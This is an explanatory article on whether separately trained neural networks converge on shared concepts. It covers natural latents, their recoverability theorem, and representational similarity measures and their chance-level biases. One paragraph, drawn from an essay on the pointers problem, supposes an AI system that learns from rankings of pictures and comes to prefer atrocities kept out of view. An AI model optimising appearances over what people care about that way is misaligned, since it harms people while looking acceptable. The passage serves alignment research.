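# Convergence between neural networks, and between networks and brains, as evidence for uniquely recoverable latent variables

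## Why is convergence taken as evidence for shared concepts?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn to make predictions from examples. Networks trained by separate teams, from different random starting points and sometimes on different data, often respond to the same inputs with similar patterns of internal activity. Some of that activity also matches recordings from human brains. In several comparisons, larger or more capable networks matched each other more closely, and researchers call this increase in similarity "convergence". A study that compares systems at only one moment can show only similarity, which is a weaker finding.

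Some researchers take convergence as evidence about the world as well as about networks. In their view, the world contains variables that any good predictor has to track, however it is built. This idea has a practical use in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. If a person and an AI system both need the variable that the person calls "tree" or "pain", an engineer could look for that variable inside the system and refer to it there.

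### Representations, observables and latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), a mathematical paper about translation between models, uses as a standard case a gas in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. The positions and speeds of the molecules in one small region are an observable, X1, and those in another small region some distance away are a second observable, X2. Observables are the variables that two agents both predict. Temperature is a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain the observables. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the remaining detail in one region barely helps predict the other.

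Most everyday words refer to latents in this sense. *The Pointers Problem*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, contrasts photon counts in the eye, which are raw data, with trees, rocks and cars, whose existence a person infers from the data. Atoms are latents too, since no video of a tree determines the position of every atom in it.

Now suppose an engineer trains a network to predict X2 from X1. The engineer chooses how many neurons each layer has and how to score errors. Training then adjusts the connection strengths in many small steps meant to reduce the error. Nobody enters a temperature. But if a middle layer has room for only a few numbers, the error falls furthest when those numbers vary with the temperature, because almost nothing else about X1 helps to predict X2. So the network can end up with an internal variable that nobody chose. Wentworth and Lorell expect this of predictors with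 an internal bottleneck, though they offer it as an intuition, not a theorem about training.

*Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a network's representation of an input as a vector, a list of numbers giving the activation of each neuron in response, usually in a single layer. Within one language model, the vector for "dog" is closer to those for "pet" and "furry" than to the one for "molasses". The individual numbers in two networks' vectors do not correspond, so researchers compare the pattern of distances between vectors within each network.

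Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing representations with latents. A network's representation is a vector that anyone with access to the network can read off. A latent is a variable in a probabilistic model, so we need a further argument to show that some part of that vector encodes it.

### Same predictions, different structure

Two models can predict the same data equally well without sharing latents. For example, two neighbours each report every evening whether there was a dog in the yard. In one model of their reports, the latent is whether a dog was there, which is true on half of the days, and each neighbour independently reports the truth 90% of the time. The neighbours agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second model contains no dog. Its only latent is the first neighbour's report, which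 is "yes" half of the time, and the second neighbour repeats that report with probability 0.82.

The two models make identical predictions about the reports, so no number of further reports from these two neighbours could distinguish them. But the dog in the first model has no counterpart in the second. Someone who knew the value of the second model's latent could guess correctly whether the dog was there at most nine times in ten. If a person thinks with the first model and an AI system uses the second, the person's instruction about the dog would not refer to any variable in the system.

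Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem of indeterminacy to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, citing his *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975). Quine began with the point that a scientific theory implies its observable consequences but they do not imply the theory, so rival theories could have the same consequences. Some of these rivals are trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives his example of a physics textbook in which the words "molecule" and "electron" are swapped throughout. The predictions stay the same, and swapping the words back restores the original. Quine cared about rivals that no such systematic translation could reconcile. He called it "an open question" whether our complete theory of the world must have rivals of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* contrasts this remark with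 the common belief that he simply accepted them.

Quine was more cautious about the idea than Wentworth and Lorell are. Their version is easier to establish, though, because it concerns probabilistic models of a few chosen observables rather than a finished science of everything. For models of that size, the example of the two neighbours is enough to establish it.

Quine's second thesis, about translation, limits how closely we can require concepts to match. A linguist who hears a foreign sentence when a rabbit runs past may translate it as "There's a rabbit" or as "There are undetached rabbit parts". With compensating changes elsewhere, both translations fit everything the speakers say and do. Similarly, one can always relabel the values of a latent in a model and adjust the rest of the model to fit, just as two thermometers can measure the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. We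 should therefore require two agents' latents to be the same only up to relabelling. A latent is uniquely recoverable if any other agent's model that explains the same observables determines it, and if every agent who finds a latent of this kind over those observables gets the same one up to relabelling.

### The argument in four premises

Indeterminacy concerns what is possible, and what happens in practice may be more orderly. Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, quotes a 1918 address in which Einstein granted that many systems of physics might in theory be equally justified, but said that in practice the phenomena always determine a single one. The following argument for shared concepts in AI, drawn from several authors, has the same form.

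1. Separately trained systems have similar representations.
2. The best explanation is that the world contains latents which good predictors must encode.
3. Anyone with access to a good predictor can recover such latents from it.
4. The concepts that human values depend on are among them.

If all four hold, then a concept such as harm has a counterpart inside any sufficiently good AI model, and engineers can find it.

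Wentworth and Lorell give four kinds of evidence for the claim of similarity. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the candidate meanings before they heard the word. Researchers find interpretable structure inside networks, including apparent representations of human concepts. Engineers graft or merge parts of different networks, and the result still works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that convergence of internal concepts is "the default outcome to at least a large extent".

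These lines of evidence differ in strength. Word learning shows that people divide the world into similar concepts, but people also have nearly the same brains, so it is weak evidence about minds in general. Interpretable features are partly a result of people searching for features they can name. For merging, Wentworth and Lorell cite a blog post about combining fine-tuned language models. Such models often share a base model, so merging them successfully is poor evidence about networks that don't share one. Most of the support therefore comes from direct comparisons of separately trained networks.

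The step from similarity to latents in the world is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how well other explanations account for the similarity. Phillip Isola, the senior author on the Huh paper, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". This argument is stronger when the systems had less in common to begin with. Networks trained on one dataset might agree because they have all learned its quirks. Agreement between networks trained on different datasets is harder to explain away, and agreement between a network trained only on text and one trained only on images is harder still. Even then, the choice of test material matters. Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised three of the paper's four authors, objects that the captions and pictures in its main comparison held much the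 same information by design, whereas most of what people see is harder to put into words.

Agreement can arise without a common object behind it, as an example from Bergström shows. In a fully dark room, a stationary spot of light appears to move, and different people see it move in very different ways. When they describe the movement to one another, their judgements soon drift towards a group norm. Bergström uses the experiment to explain how scientists reach consensus about which theory is better. Networks that learn from overlapping bodies of human text could likewise converge without a common object behind their agreement.

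The example of the two neighbours shows that a model can predict perfectly and still lack a latent that another model contains, so good prediction alone does not guarantee recovery. Wentworth and Lorell say the evidence of convergence came without "robust guarantees", and they wrote their paper to supply some. They prove a guarantee for latents that meet two conditions, which temperature in the gas approximately satisfies but the dog in the yard does not.

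*The Pointers Problem* explains why the premise about values makes the argument matter. People care about how things are, including things they will never see. The essay imagines an AI system that learns what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank those worlds. People rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves. They do not mark down a world where the killing stayed out of the news, so the system learns to prefer atrocities that nobody photographs. To avoid this, the system would have to work with the latent variable (whether people are being killed) rather than the observable one (whether the pictures show it). But latents in a person's model of the world need not correspond to anything outside that model. Someone may sincerely care about the happiness of ghosts, and no amount of convergence among good predictors will produce a variable for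 that.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In AI alignment, the natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth (2021) set it out as a research project in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An abstraction here is a short summary of a system that keeps what matters for predicting things far away from it. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters for predicting the rest of the gearbox.

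Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims: that most physical systems have such short summaries, that people use these summaries in ordinary thought and language, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems learn to use them as well. One could test the first by simulating a system in detail and measuring how much information survives at a distance, the second by checking whether people recognise what survives, and the third by training networks on the simulation to see whether they learn it. The long-term aim was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take an environment and return its abstractions in a standard form.

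In the comments under the post, one reader objected that different cultures, and even different academic fields, form different abstractions although their members have practically identical brains. This reader also proposed separating the modest claim that useful abstractions exist from the strong claim that there is a single natural set of them. Alignment becomes much easier only if the strong claim is true. Another reader thought the hypothesis was more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

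The work that followed was mostly theoretical. An early result concerned chains of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Far enough along such a chain, the remaining information about the first variable passes from each variable to the next almost without loss. Later versions defined abstractions as redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system.

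About two years into the project, critics who had worked through the proofs listed what was missing. The results measured information but did not account for how a system encodes it. A message in an unbreakable cipher keeps all of its information but is useless to the person holding it, so two systems could share an abstraction on paper while neither could read the other's. The theorems also described limits at infinite distance, whereas the speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it and not to anyone in another galaxy. The definitions also depended on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right, so that each position reveals which side the other particle is on. If the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, as physicists often do, the shared information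 can vanish. Finally, most of the experiments that had motivated the theory had not been run.

Wentworth accepted the points about encoding and infinite limits, but replied to the one about the choice of variables that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. The critics were not persuaded, and the 2025 paper does not settle the question, because it assumes that both agents already agree on how to divide what they observe. It does address the objection about limits, because its theorems hold with explicit error bounds for a finite number of observables. It does not address the objection about encoding, since one agent's latent may be a function of another's even if nobody could compute that function in practice.

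The dispute over the strong claim has continued in essays such as *Abstractions are not Natural*. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers. It lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among the field's outputs. They came to the question from computer vision, puzzled about why larger networks got better at so many tasks at once.

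## When is one agent's latent guaranteed to be recoverable from another's?

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, but each explains the observables with their own latent. Alice can inspect her latent but knows nothing about Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell asked what Alice would have to check about her latent to be sure that Bob's determines it, whichever latent he uses. They answered that she would have to check two conditions, mediation and redundancy.

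### Mediation and redundancy

A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent once we know L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)

Anything we could learn about X2 from X1, we already know from L. In the example of the two neighbours, the dog mediates between the reports, because each neighbour makes mistakes independently of the other. The first neighbour's report also mediates, but trivially, because once we know that report, there is nothing left to learn about it from the second one.

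A variable L' is redundant over X1 and X2 if each of them alone is enough to determine it, so that some functions f1 and f2 give

L' = f1(X1) = f2(X2)

with probability 1. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a picture, which a viewer can work out from any one of many small patches. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The dog is only a mediator, since a single report is wrong one time in ten.

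Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so we need a measure of error. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has none. H(L'|X1) is the average uncertainty about L' left after seeing X1. L' is redundant to within an error e_red if H(L'|Xi) is at most e_red for each observable Xi. One neighbour's report reduces the uncertainty about the dog from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

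The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions measures the error in mediation. It is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation drawn from the first distribution gives for the first over the second. The first is the true joint distribution of X1, X2 and L. The second is P(L) × P(X1|L) × P(X2|L), which keeps each observable's relation to L but makes the observables independent given L. L mediates to within an error e_med if this divergence is at most e_med. With two observables, the divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X1;X2|L), which is the number of bits that X1 still gives about X2 once L is known.

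### The theorem and its proof

If L mediates between the observables and L' is redundant over them, then L determines L'. If these conditions hold only approximately, with error e_med for mediation and e_red for redundancy, the remaining uncertainty about L' given L is at most e_med + 2 e_red.

Intuitively, L contains all the information that X1 and X2 share. L' can be recovered from either one alone, so it must also be recoverable from L. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams of how the variables depend on one another, but a short entropy argument is enough for two observables.

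1. H(L'|L) = I(L';X1|L) + H(L'|L,X1). For someone who knows L, the uncertainty about L' splits into the part that seeing X1 would remove and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most H(L'|X1), because knowing L as well as X1 cannot make anyone less certain on average.

2. I(L';X1|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + I(X1;L'|L,X2). What X1 reveals about L' cannot exceed what it reveals about L' and X2 together. That total is what X1 reveals about X2, plus what it then adds about L' for someone who has also seen X2.

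3. I(X1;L'|L,X2) ≤ H(L'|X2). X1 cannot remove more uncertainty about L' than there is, and someone who has seen X2 has at most H(L'|X2) left.

Putting these together gives

H(L'|L) ≤ I(X1;X2|L) + H(L'|X1) + H(L'|X2)

The first term on the right is at most e_med, and the other two are each at most e_red. If all three terms are zero, L determines L' exactly.

The dog example shows that the bound is of little use when redundancy fails. Let L' be the dog and L the first neighbour's report. The mediation error is zero and each redundancy error is 0.47 bits, so the bound is 0.94 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing, because the dog carries only 1 bit of uncertainty.

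### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. It is redundant, so any mediator Bob might use determines it. Her latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains at least the same information. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable. In the gas, for example, a complete record of the molecules between two distant regions mediates between those regions, and it also determines the temperature. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant because either region is enough to determine it, and the temperature determines it too.

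If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling. A natural latent is uniquely recoverable in this sense.

The converse also has a short proof. Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2, and he can use X2 for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of his in every case, then X1 and X2 must each determine it on their own, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem also assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of the paper, a constant would qualify, because every latent determines a constant.

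The converse is only about a guarantee that holds for every latent Bob could use. Agents can still agree on a latent that fails the conditions. For example, if Alice and Bob both happen to think in terms of dogs, they share that latent even though it isn't a natural latent. But their agreement then needs some cause other than their equally good predictions, such as similar brains or similar training.

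Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to changes in scientific theory. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world and uses a natural latent over them, then any later theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the connection between those parts must determine that latent. They expect natural latents to be common in practice, because a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs benefits from tracking information it can recover from any of them.

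### A worked example with coins

Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are X1 and X2, the bias is L, and the median of the first batch is L'.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second nearly determines it, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the remaining uncertainty by summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 pairs of head counts, and got 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about the same answer. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one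 half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the median. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

The median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only about one of the nearly four bits of information that two batches of 1,000 flips share. Someone who knew only that the first batch was mostly heads could still learn a great deal about the second from the first batch's exact count of heads. The bias explains everything the batches share, but no finite number of flips reveals it exactly.

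### Why exact natural latents are rare

An exactly redundant variable is a function of X1 that always equals some function of X2. We can find these variables by listing the possible values of X1 on one side of a page and those of X2 on the other, and drawing a line between every pair of values that can occur together. A redundant variable must have the same value all along any path of lines. If the lines connect everything, only a constant is redundant, however strongly X1 and X2 are correlated.

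Information theorists studied this question long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Gács and Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest variable that can be computed with certainty from either. In 1975 Wyner asked instead how much information the simplest exact mediator must carry. The monograph *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) compares both quantities with mutual information, which is never smaller than Gács and Körner's and never larger than Wyner's. All three are equal only if the observables are independent given their common part, which is the condition for an exact natural latent. Banerjee (2015), in *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, calls pairs that meet this condition "perfectly resolvable".

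Even very slight noise breaks the equality. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a 2026 post on natural latents, gives an example in which X1 is a fair bit and X2 is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin flip replaces the copy. All four combinations are possible, so nothing is exactly redundant, although the two bits still share almost all their information. The reports about the dog are a noisier pair of the same kind, and the dog is their simplest exact mediator.

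| Pair of observables | Bits that either one reveals with certainty | Bits that one gives about the other | Bits in the simplest exact mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a fair bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy with 1% noise | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| Two neighbours' reports | 0 | 0.320 | 0.742 |

Temperature avoids this problem only because the theorem tolerates error. Two regions of the gas yield slightly different estimates of the temperature. In principle, any estimate from one region could occur with any estimate from the other, but large disagreements are so improbable that the errors are tiny. The mediation error is also small, because chaotic collisions destroy almost every other trace that one region leaves on another. Wentworth and Lorell expect the same pattern over time. If a long process preserves some quantity and thoroughly mixes everything else, that quantity should be an approximate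 natural latent between the beginning and the end.

### How good can an approximate natural latent be?

Wentworth and Lorell's other example is a die of unknown bias. X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 is the next 500. The bias exactly mediates between X1 and X2, and each half gives nearly the same estimate of it.

How close the bias comes to being redundant depends on how we measure redundancy. The exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no run of rolls determines them all, so H(L'|X1) is infinite. We can either round the bias or use a looser form of redundancy, which ignores uncertainty that neither observable could remove and counts only what X2 would add about the latent once X1 is known. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, from the same 2026 series, calculates this amount for a single unknown probability, such as that of rolling a six. A second run of equal length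 doubles the sample and so halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information. Making both runs longer does not reduce this error, because the second run still doubles the sample.

The post derives similar limits for pairs of variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. As their correlation approaches 1, the redundancy error of the best exact mediator rises towards half a bit. Allowing some mediation error helps, but the larger of the two errors still cannot fall below about a fifth of a bit. This is small compared with the many bits that strongly correlated variables can share, but for weakly correlated variables the error can exceed all the information they share.

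The looser form allows what Wentworth and Lorell call stochastic natural latents. In a reader's example, which they endorsed, a fogged mirror and goose pimples both depend on the temperature of a room. The mirror and the skin provide no information about each other once the temperature is known, and the skin adds almost nothing about the temperature once the mirror has been observed. Neither is enough to determine the exact temperature, but if the mirror and the skin change at about the same point, both show whether the temperature is above or below it.

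The theorem needs a variable that either observable nearly determines, like that threshold. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in August 2025 that such a variable exists whenever a stochastic natural latent does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it. A year later, *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof, which AI models helped to write and the proof-checking program Lean verified. It shows that if a stochastic natural latent's errors total s, then some function of the observables has errors that total at most 1,771 × s. Readers soon lowered the constant to 96, and experiments suggest that the best possible value is about 2.

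A factor of 96 is too large for most uses. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* points out that some approximate natural latent always exists for trivial reasons. A constant latent is perfectly redundant, and its mediation error is just the mutual information of the observables. A copy of one observable mediates perfectly, and its redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about it given the other. For the neighbours' reports, the constant latent has an error of 0.32 bits. A stochastic latent over those reports would need errors totalling less than about 0.003 bits before the new theorem guaranteed anything better than a constant latent. So calling something an approximate natural latent means little unless its errors are well below these trivial ones.

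### Many observables

The theorem also holds for more than two observables if each one alone nearly determines L', since the proof can use any two and ignore the rest. It needs at least two because any latent trivially satisfies the mediation condition when there is only one observable.

But a single observable often reveals very little. One roll of a die gives almost no evidence about its bias, although any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give almost the same estimate. This is a weaker kind of redundancy, in which the latent can be recovered even when any one observable is left out, and Wentworth and Lorell's error bound for it grows with the number of observables. They recommend grouping the rolls into two halves and applying the theorem to those. For the same reason, the observables in the gas are whole regions rather than single molecules.

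Readers of an earlier version of the theory asked whether everyday concepts fit these conditions. One mentioned average differences between men and women, which nobody could learn by meeting one of each. Wentworth replied that the averages in a large sample barely change when any one person is removed, so the weaker condition allows them. Another reader thought that mediation was too strong a requirement for a concept such as "human". People fall into overlapping groups whose members resemble one another, so a latent that made all individuals independent would have to encode every such group, which is far more than anyone means by the word. The objection seems right about ordinary words, since they may stand for only part of the theorem's latent, which explains everything the observables share.

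### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, though they may disagree about everything else. A small KL divergence between their predictions is not enough to guarantee similar natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, so that the output X2 equals the input X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2^50. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and Bob's is a constant, with errors of around a billionth of a bit, yet the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits.

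Some readers doubted that this was a defect, because Alice and Bob believe that they live in very different worlds, and 50 bits of evidence, which a short message could supply, may rightly change how someone divides up a system. Others expected realistic agents to keep both hypotheses in mind, with a separate latent for each. Alice and Bob could also test the channel. The post offers a partial fix by constructing natural latents in a way that keeps them close when the predictions are close, but the error bound again grows with the number of observables.

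The gap matters for AI because a system that knows more than people will not predict exactly as they do. One reader noted that if the theorem held for approximate agreement, people and a far more capable system would have to share latents wherever the system predicted only slightly better. Greater ability could undermine this, as in the gas example. If one side of the container was once hotter, the molecules' exact positions and speeds still carry traces of that history, and an agent with unlimited computing power could use them to find connections between regions that temperature does not explain.

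The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2, an assumption that the earlier critics of natural abstractions had already questioned. In one example from the discussions, three boxes of doughnuts have the same ratio of large to small, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. There may be no natural latent if each doughnut is treated as a single observable, but one can appear if size and flavour are treated as separate observables. The reader who suggested this split conceded that if people can keep splitting observables until a latent appears, they can find something in common between almost any objects.

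Finally, Bob's latent must mediate between the observables in his own model. Suppose he tracks only whether the gas is hotter than 50°C. Two regions of the gas remain correlated even given that information, and he cannot recover Alice's temperature from it. The theorem also leaves open where in Bob's head, or in which layers of a network, a mediating latent would be.

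## What do measures of representational similarity measure?

The theorem compares latents, but researchers can record only a network's representations. To compare two networks, they run both on the same n inputs and write the results as two tables, A and B. Each row holds the representation of one input, and each column holds the activations of one neuron. The rows of the two tables correspond but the columns do not, and one table may have more columns than the other. Any measure of similarity therefore has to ignore some differences between the tables, and the measures in use differ in which ones they ignore.

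### Which differences should count?

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds of change that a measure may ignore. Four are a reordering of the neurons, a rotation or reflection of the whole cloud of points, a uniform rescaling, and a shift of every point by the same amount. The other two are broader. They are any invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others, and any such map combined with a shift.

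Some researchers favoured similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, because the next layer of a network could undo such a map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced the measure CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), preferred to ignore only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. They pointed out that if a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, an invertible linear map can turn almost any representation into any other, so a measure that ignores these maps gives nearly every pair a perfect score. They also argued that stretching a representation changes how a network trains.

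### The main measures

In the formulas below, each column of A and B has had its mean subtracted, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a table M.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ × ‖BᵀB‖)

The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. We can get the same number by tabulating the inner products between all pairs of inputs in each network and measuring how well the two tables match, so CKA is high when the same pairs have large inner products in both networks. A kernel version replaces the inner product with another function of two points, such as one that decreases with distance.

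Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience. For each of two systems, the researcher lists the distances between the representations of n inputs, one for each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, and then correlates the two lists, usually by rank. A rank correlation stays the same under any change that keeps the distances in the same order.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's neurons and the weighted sum of B's neurons that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to A's or B's activity doesn't change the score, so a feature with low variance counts as much as one with high variance.

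The Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating and reflecting one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible:

distance(A, B) = the smallest value of ‖A − BQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

If the networks have different widths, the researcher adds columns of zeros to the smaller table to make the two the same size. Unlike CKA, this distance depends on overall scale unless the researcher normalises the tables first.

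Mutual kNN uses only the identity of near neighbours. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in network A, then

mutual kNN(A, B) = the average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

It ignores any change that leaves every input with the same k neighbours, however much the distances change.

Linear predictivity, a common measure in comparisons with brains, is the share of variation in B that a linear regression from A can predict. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses a least-squares fit of this kind as a similarity index between networks. Linear predictivity is asymmetric, since A may predict B well even when B predicts A badly.

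Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter joins the first half of network A to the second half of network B through a new layer, trains only that layer, and measures how much accuracy the combined network loses. The new layer has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task by itself. Success means a simple map from A's representation can supply what B's later layers need. Stitching can succeed even if the two representations have different distances between inputs, or if A's contains information that B doesn't use.

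### Six items by hand

Suppose two networks both represent each of six items by a single number. For each network, we can then place the items on a line and find each item's two nearest neighbours.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 5 | wolf, cat | cat, horse | 1 |
| Wolf | 1 | 0 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 |
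| Cat | 3 | 6 | wolf, dog | dog, horse | 1 |
| Horse | 7 | 9 | cat, cart | cart, cat | 2 |
| Cart | 12 | 11 | car, horse | horse, cat | 1 |
| Car | 14 | 17 | cart, horse | cart, horse | 2 |

The networks share 9 of the 12 neighbours, so mutual kNN with k = 2 is 0.75. Because each network gives each item a single number, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.84. RSA, the rank correlation between the two lists of 15 distances, is 0.64.

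These numbers are all correct, but they are on different scales and have different chance baselines. Mutual kNN averages 0.40, CKA 0.20 and RSA 0 over all 720 ways of pairing the items in A with the items in B, with both sets of positions kept fixed. Mutual kNN is higher than RSA for these six items, but a random pairing would give more than half of its score on average.

### Why a raw score has no natural zero

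The expected mutual kNN score by chance is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and k is the number of neighbours counted for each item. This is because, if two networks' representations are unrelated, each of an item's k neighbours in the first network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being its neighbour in the second. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, chance is about 0.0098, so a score of 0.10 is about ten times chance. With the same k but only 101 items, a score of 0.10 is exactly chance.

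The chance level of CKA depends on the width of the layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* for two unrelated networks whose features are "white", meaning that they are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. The argument for two layers of width d goes as follows.

1. The true covariance between any feature of A and any feature of B is zero, but the covariance estimated from n inputs misses zero slightly. Its square averages 1/(n−1). There are d² such pairs, so the squared covariances add up to about d²/n.

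2. The denominator of CKA depends on the covariances within each network. The d variances are each about 1 and contribute d in total. The roughly d² covariances between different features again miss zero slightly and contribute about d²/n. The square root of this total, multiplied by the same quantity for the other network, gives d + d²/n.

3. Dividing the first result by the second gives an expected CKA of about (d/n)/(1 + d/n).

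Two unrelated networks therefore score about 0.5 when d equals n, and about 0.89 when d is eight times n. Gröger and colleagues prove the first step and give the chance level only to leading order, as d/n. This approximation is accurate for narrow layers, but it exceeds 1 when d is larger than n because it lacks the extra term in the denominator.

Features in real networks are not white, because a few directions usually carry much of the variance. The same calculation then holds if d is replaced by the effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares. The chance level for a real layer may therefore be well below the value for white features. But the problem also arises in practice. The best-known comparison of language and vision models, which Gröger and colleagues repeated, used 1,024 inputs and layers whose widths ranged from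 about 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. If wider models have a higher chance level, raw CKA can rise with model size even when the models' representations are not converging.

Width also inflates CKA when two networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues consider pairs of representations in which half of the variance comes from a common signal. The true CKA, with unlimited data, is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs the estimate approaches 1 as the layers get wider. This happens because, in a space with very many independent dimensions, each input has a large inner product only with itself, so the two networks' tables of inner products match almost perfectly.

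A modified formula for CKA removes this bias by correcting for the products of inputs with themselves. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends it for comparisons with brains, where recordings often cover few stimuli. Other measures would need their own formulas. The Procrustes score's chance level rises with width much as CKA's does, and average CCA's chance level peaks when the width is close to the number of inputs. RSA is an exception because its chance level stays near zero at any width. It is a correlation between lists of distances, and unrelated lists are as likely to correlate negatively as positively.

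### Reporting the best of many layers

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. If all the scores were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the highest of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 2,304 would be about 3.5 above. Deeper networks can therefore look more similar just because more pairs were compared.

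Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but adding layers still tends to raise the highest similarity found between any two layers. When Gröger and colleagues simulated networks whose layers were pure noise, the highest CKA between two networks was greater with 128 layers each than with 2.

The size of this effect depends on the measure. For mutual kNN with k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 0.001 if we treat the inputs as contributing independently. Searching over 2,304 pairs would then add only about 0.003 to the chance level of 0.0098, which is small compared with the chance levels that width alone can produce in CKA.

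### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose one correction for any measure, which is to find its chance level by experiment. To compare one layer of network A with one layer of network B:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.

2. Shuffle the rows of B, so that the representation of one input in A sits beside the representation of some other input in B, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200 shuffles.

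3. Put the K shuffled scores and the real one in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With K = 200, it is the 191st of 201 scores.

4. If the real score is not above the threshold, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise it is (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), so a perfect match still scores 1.

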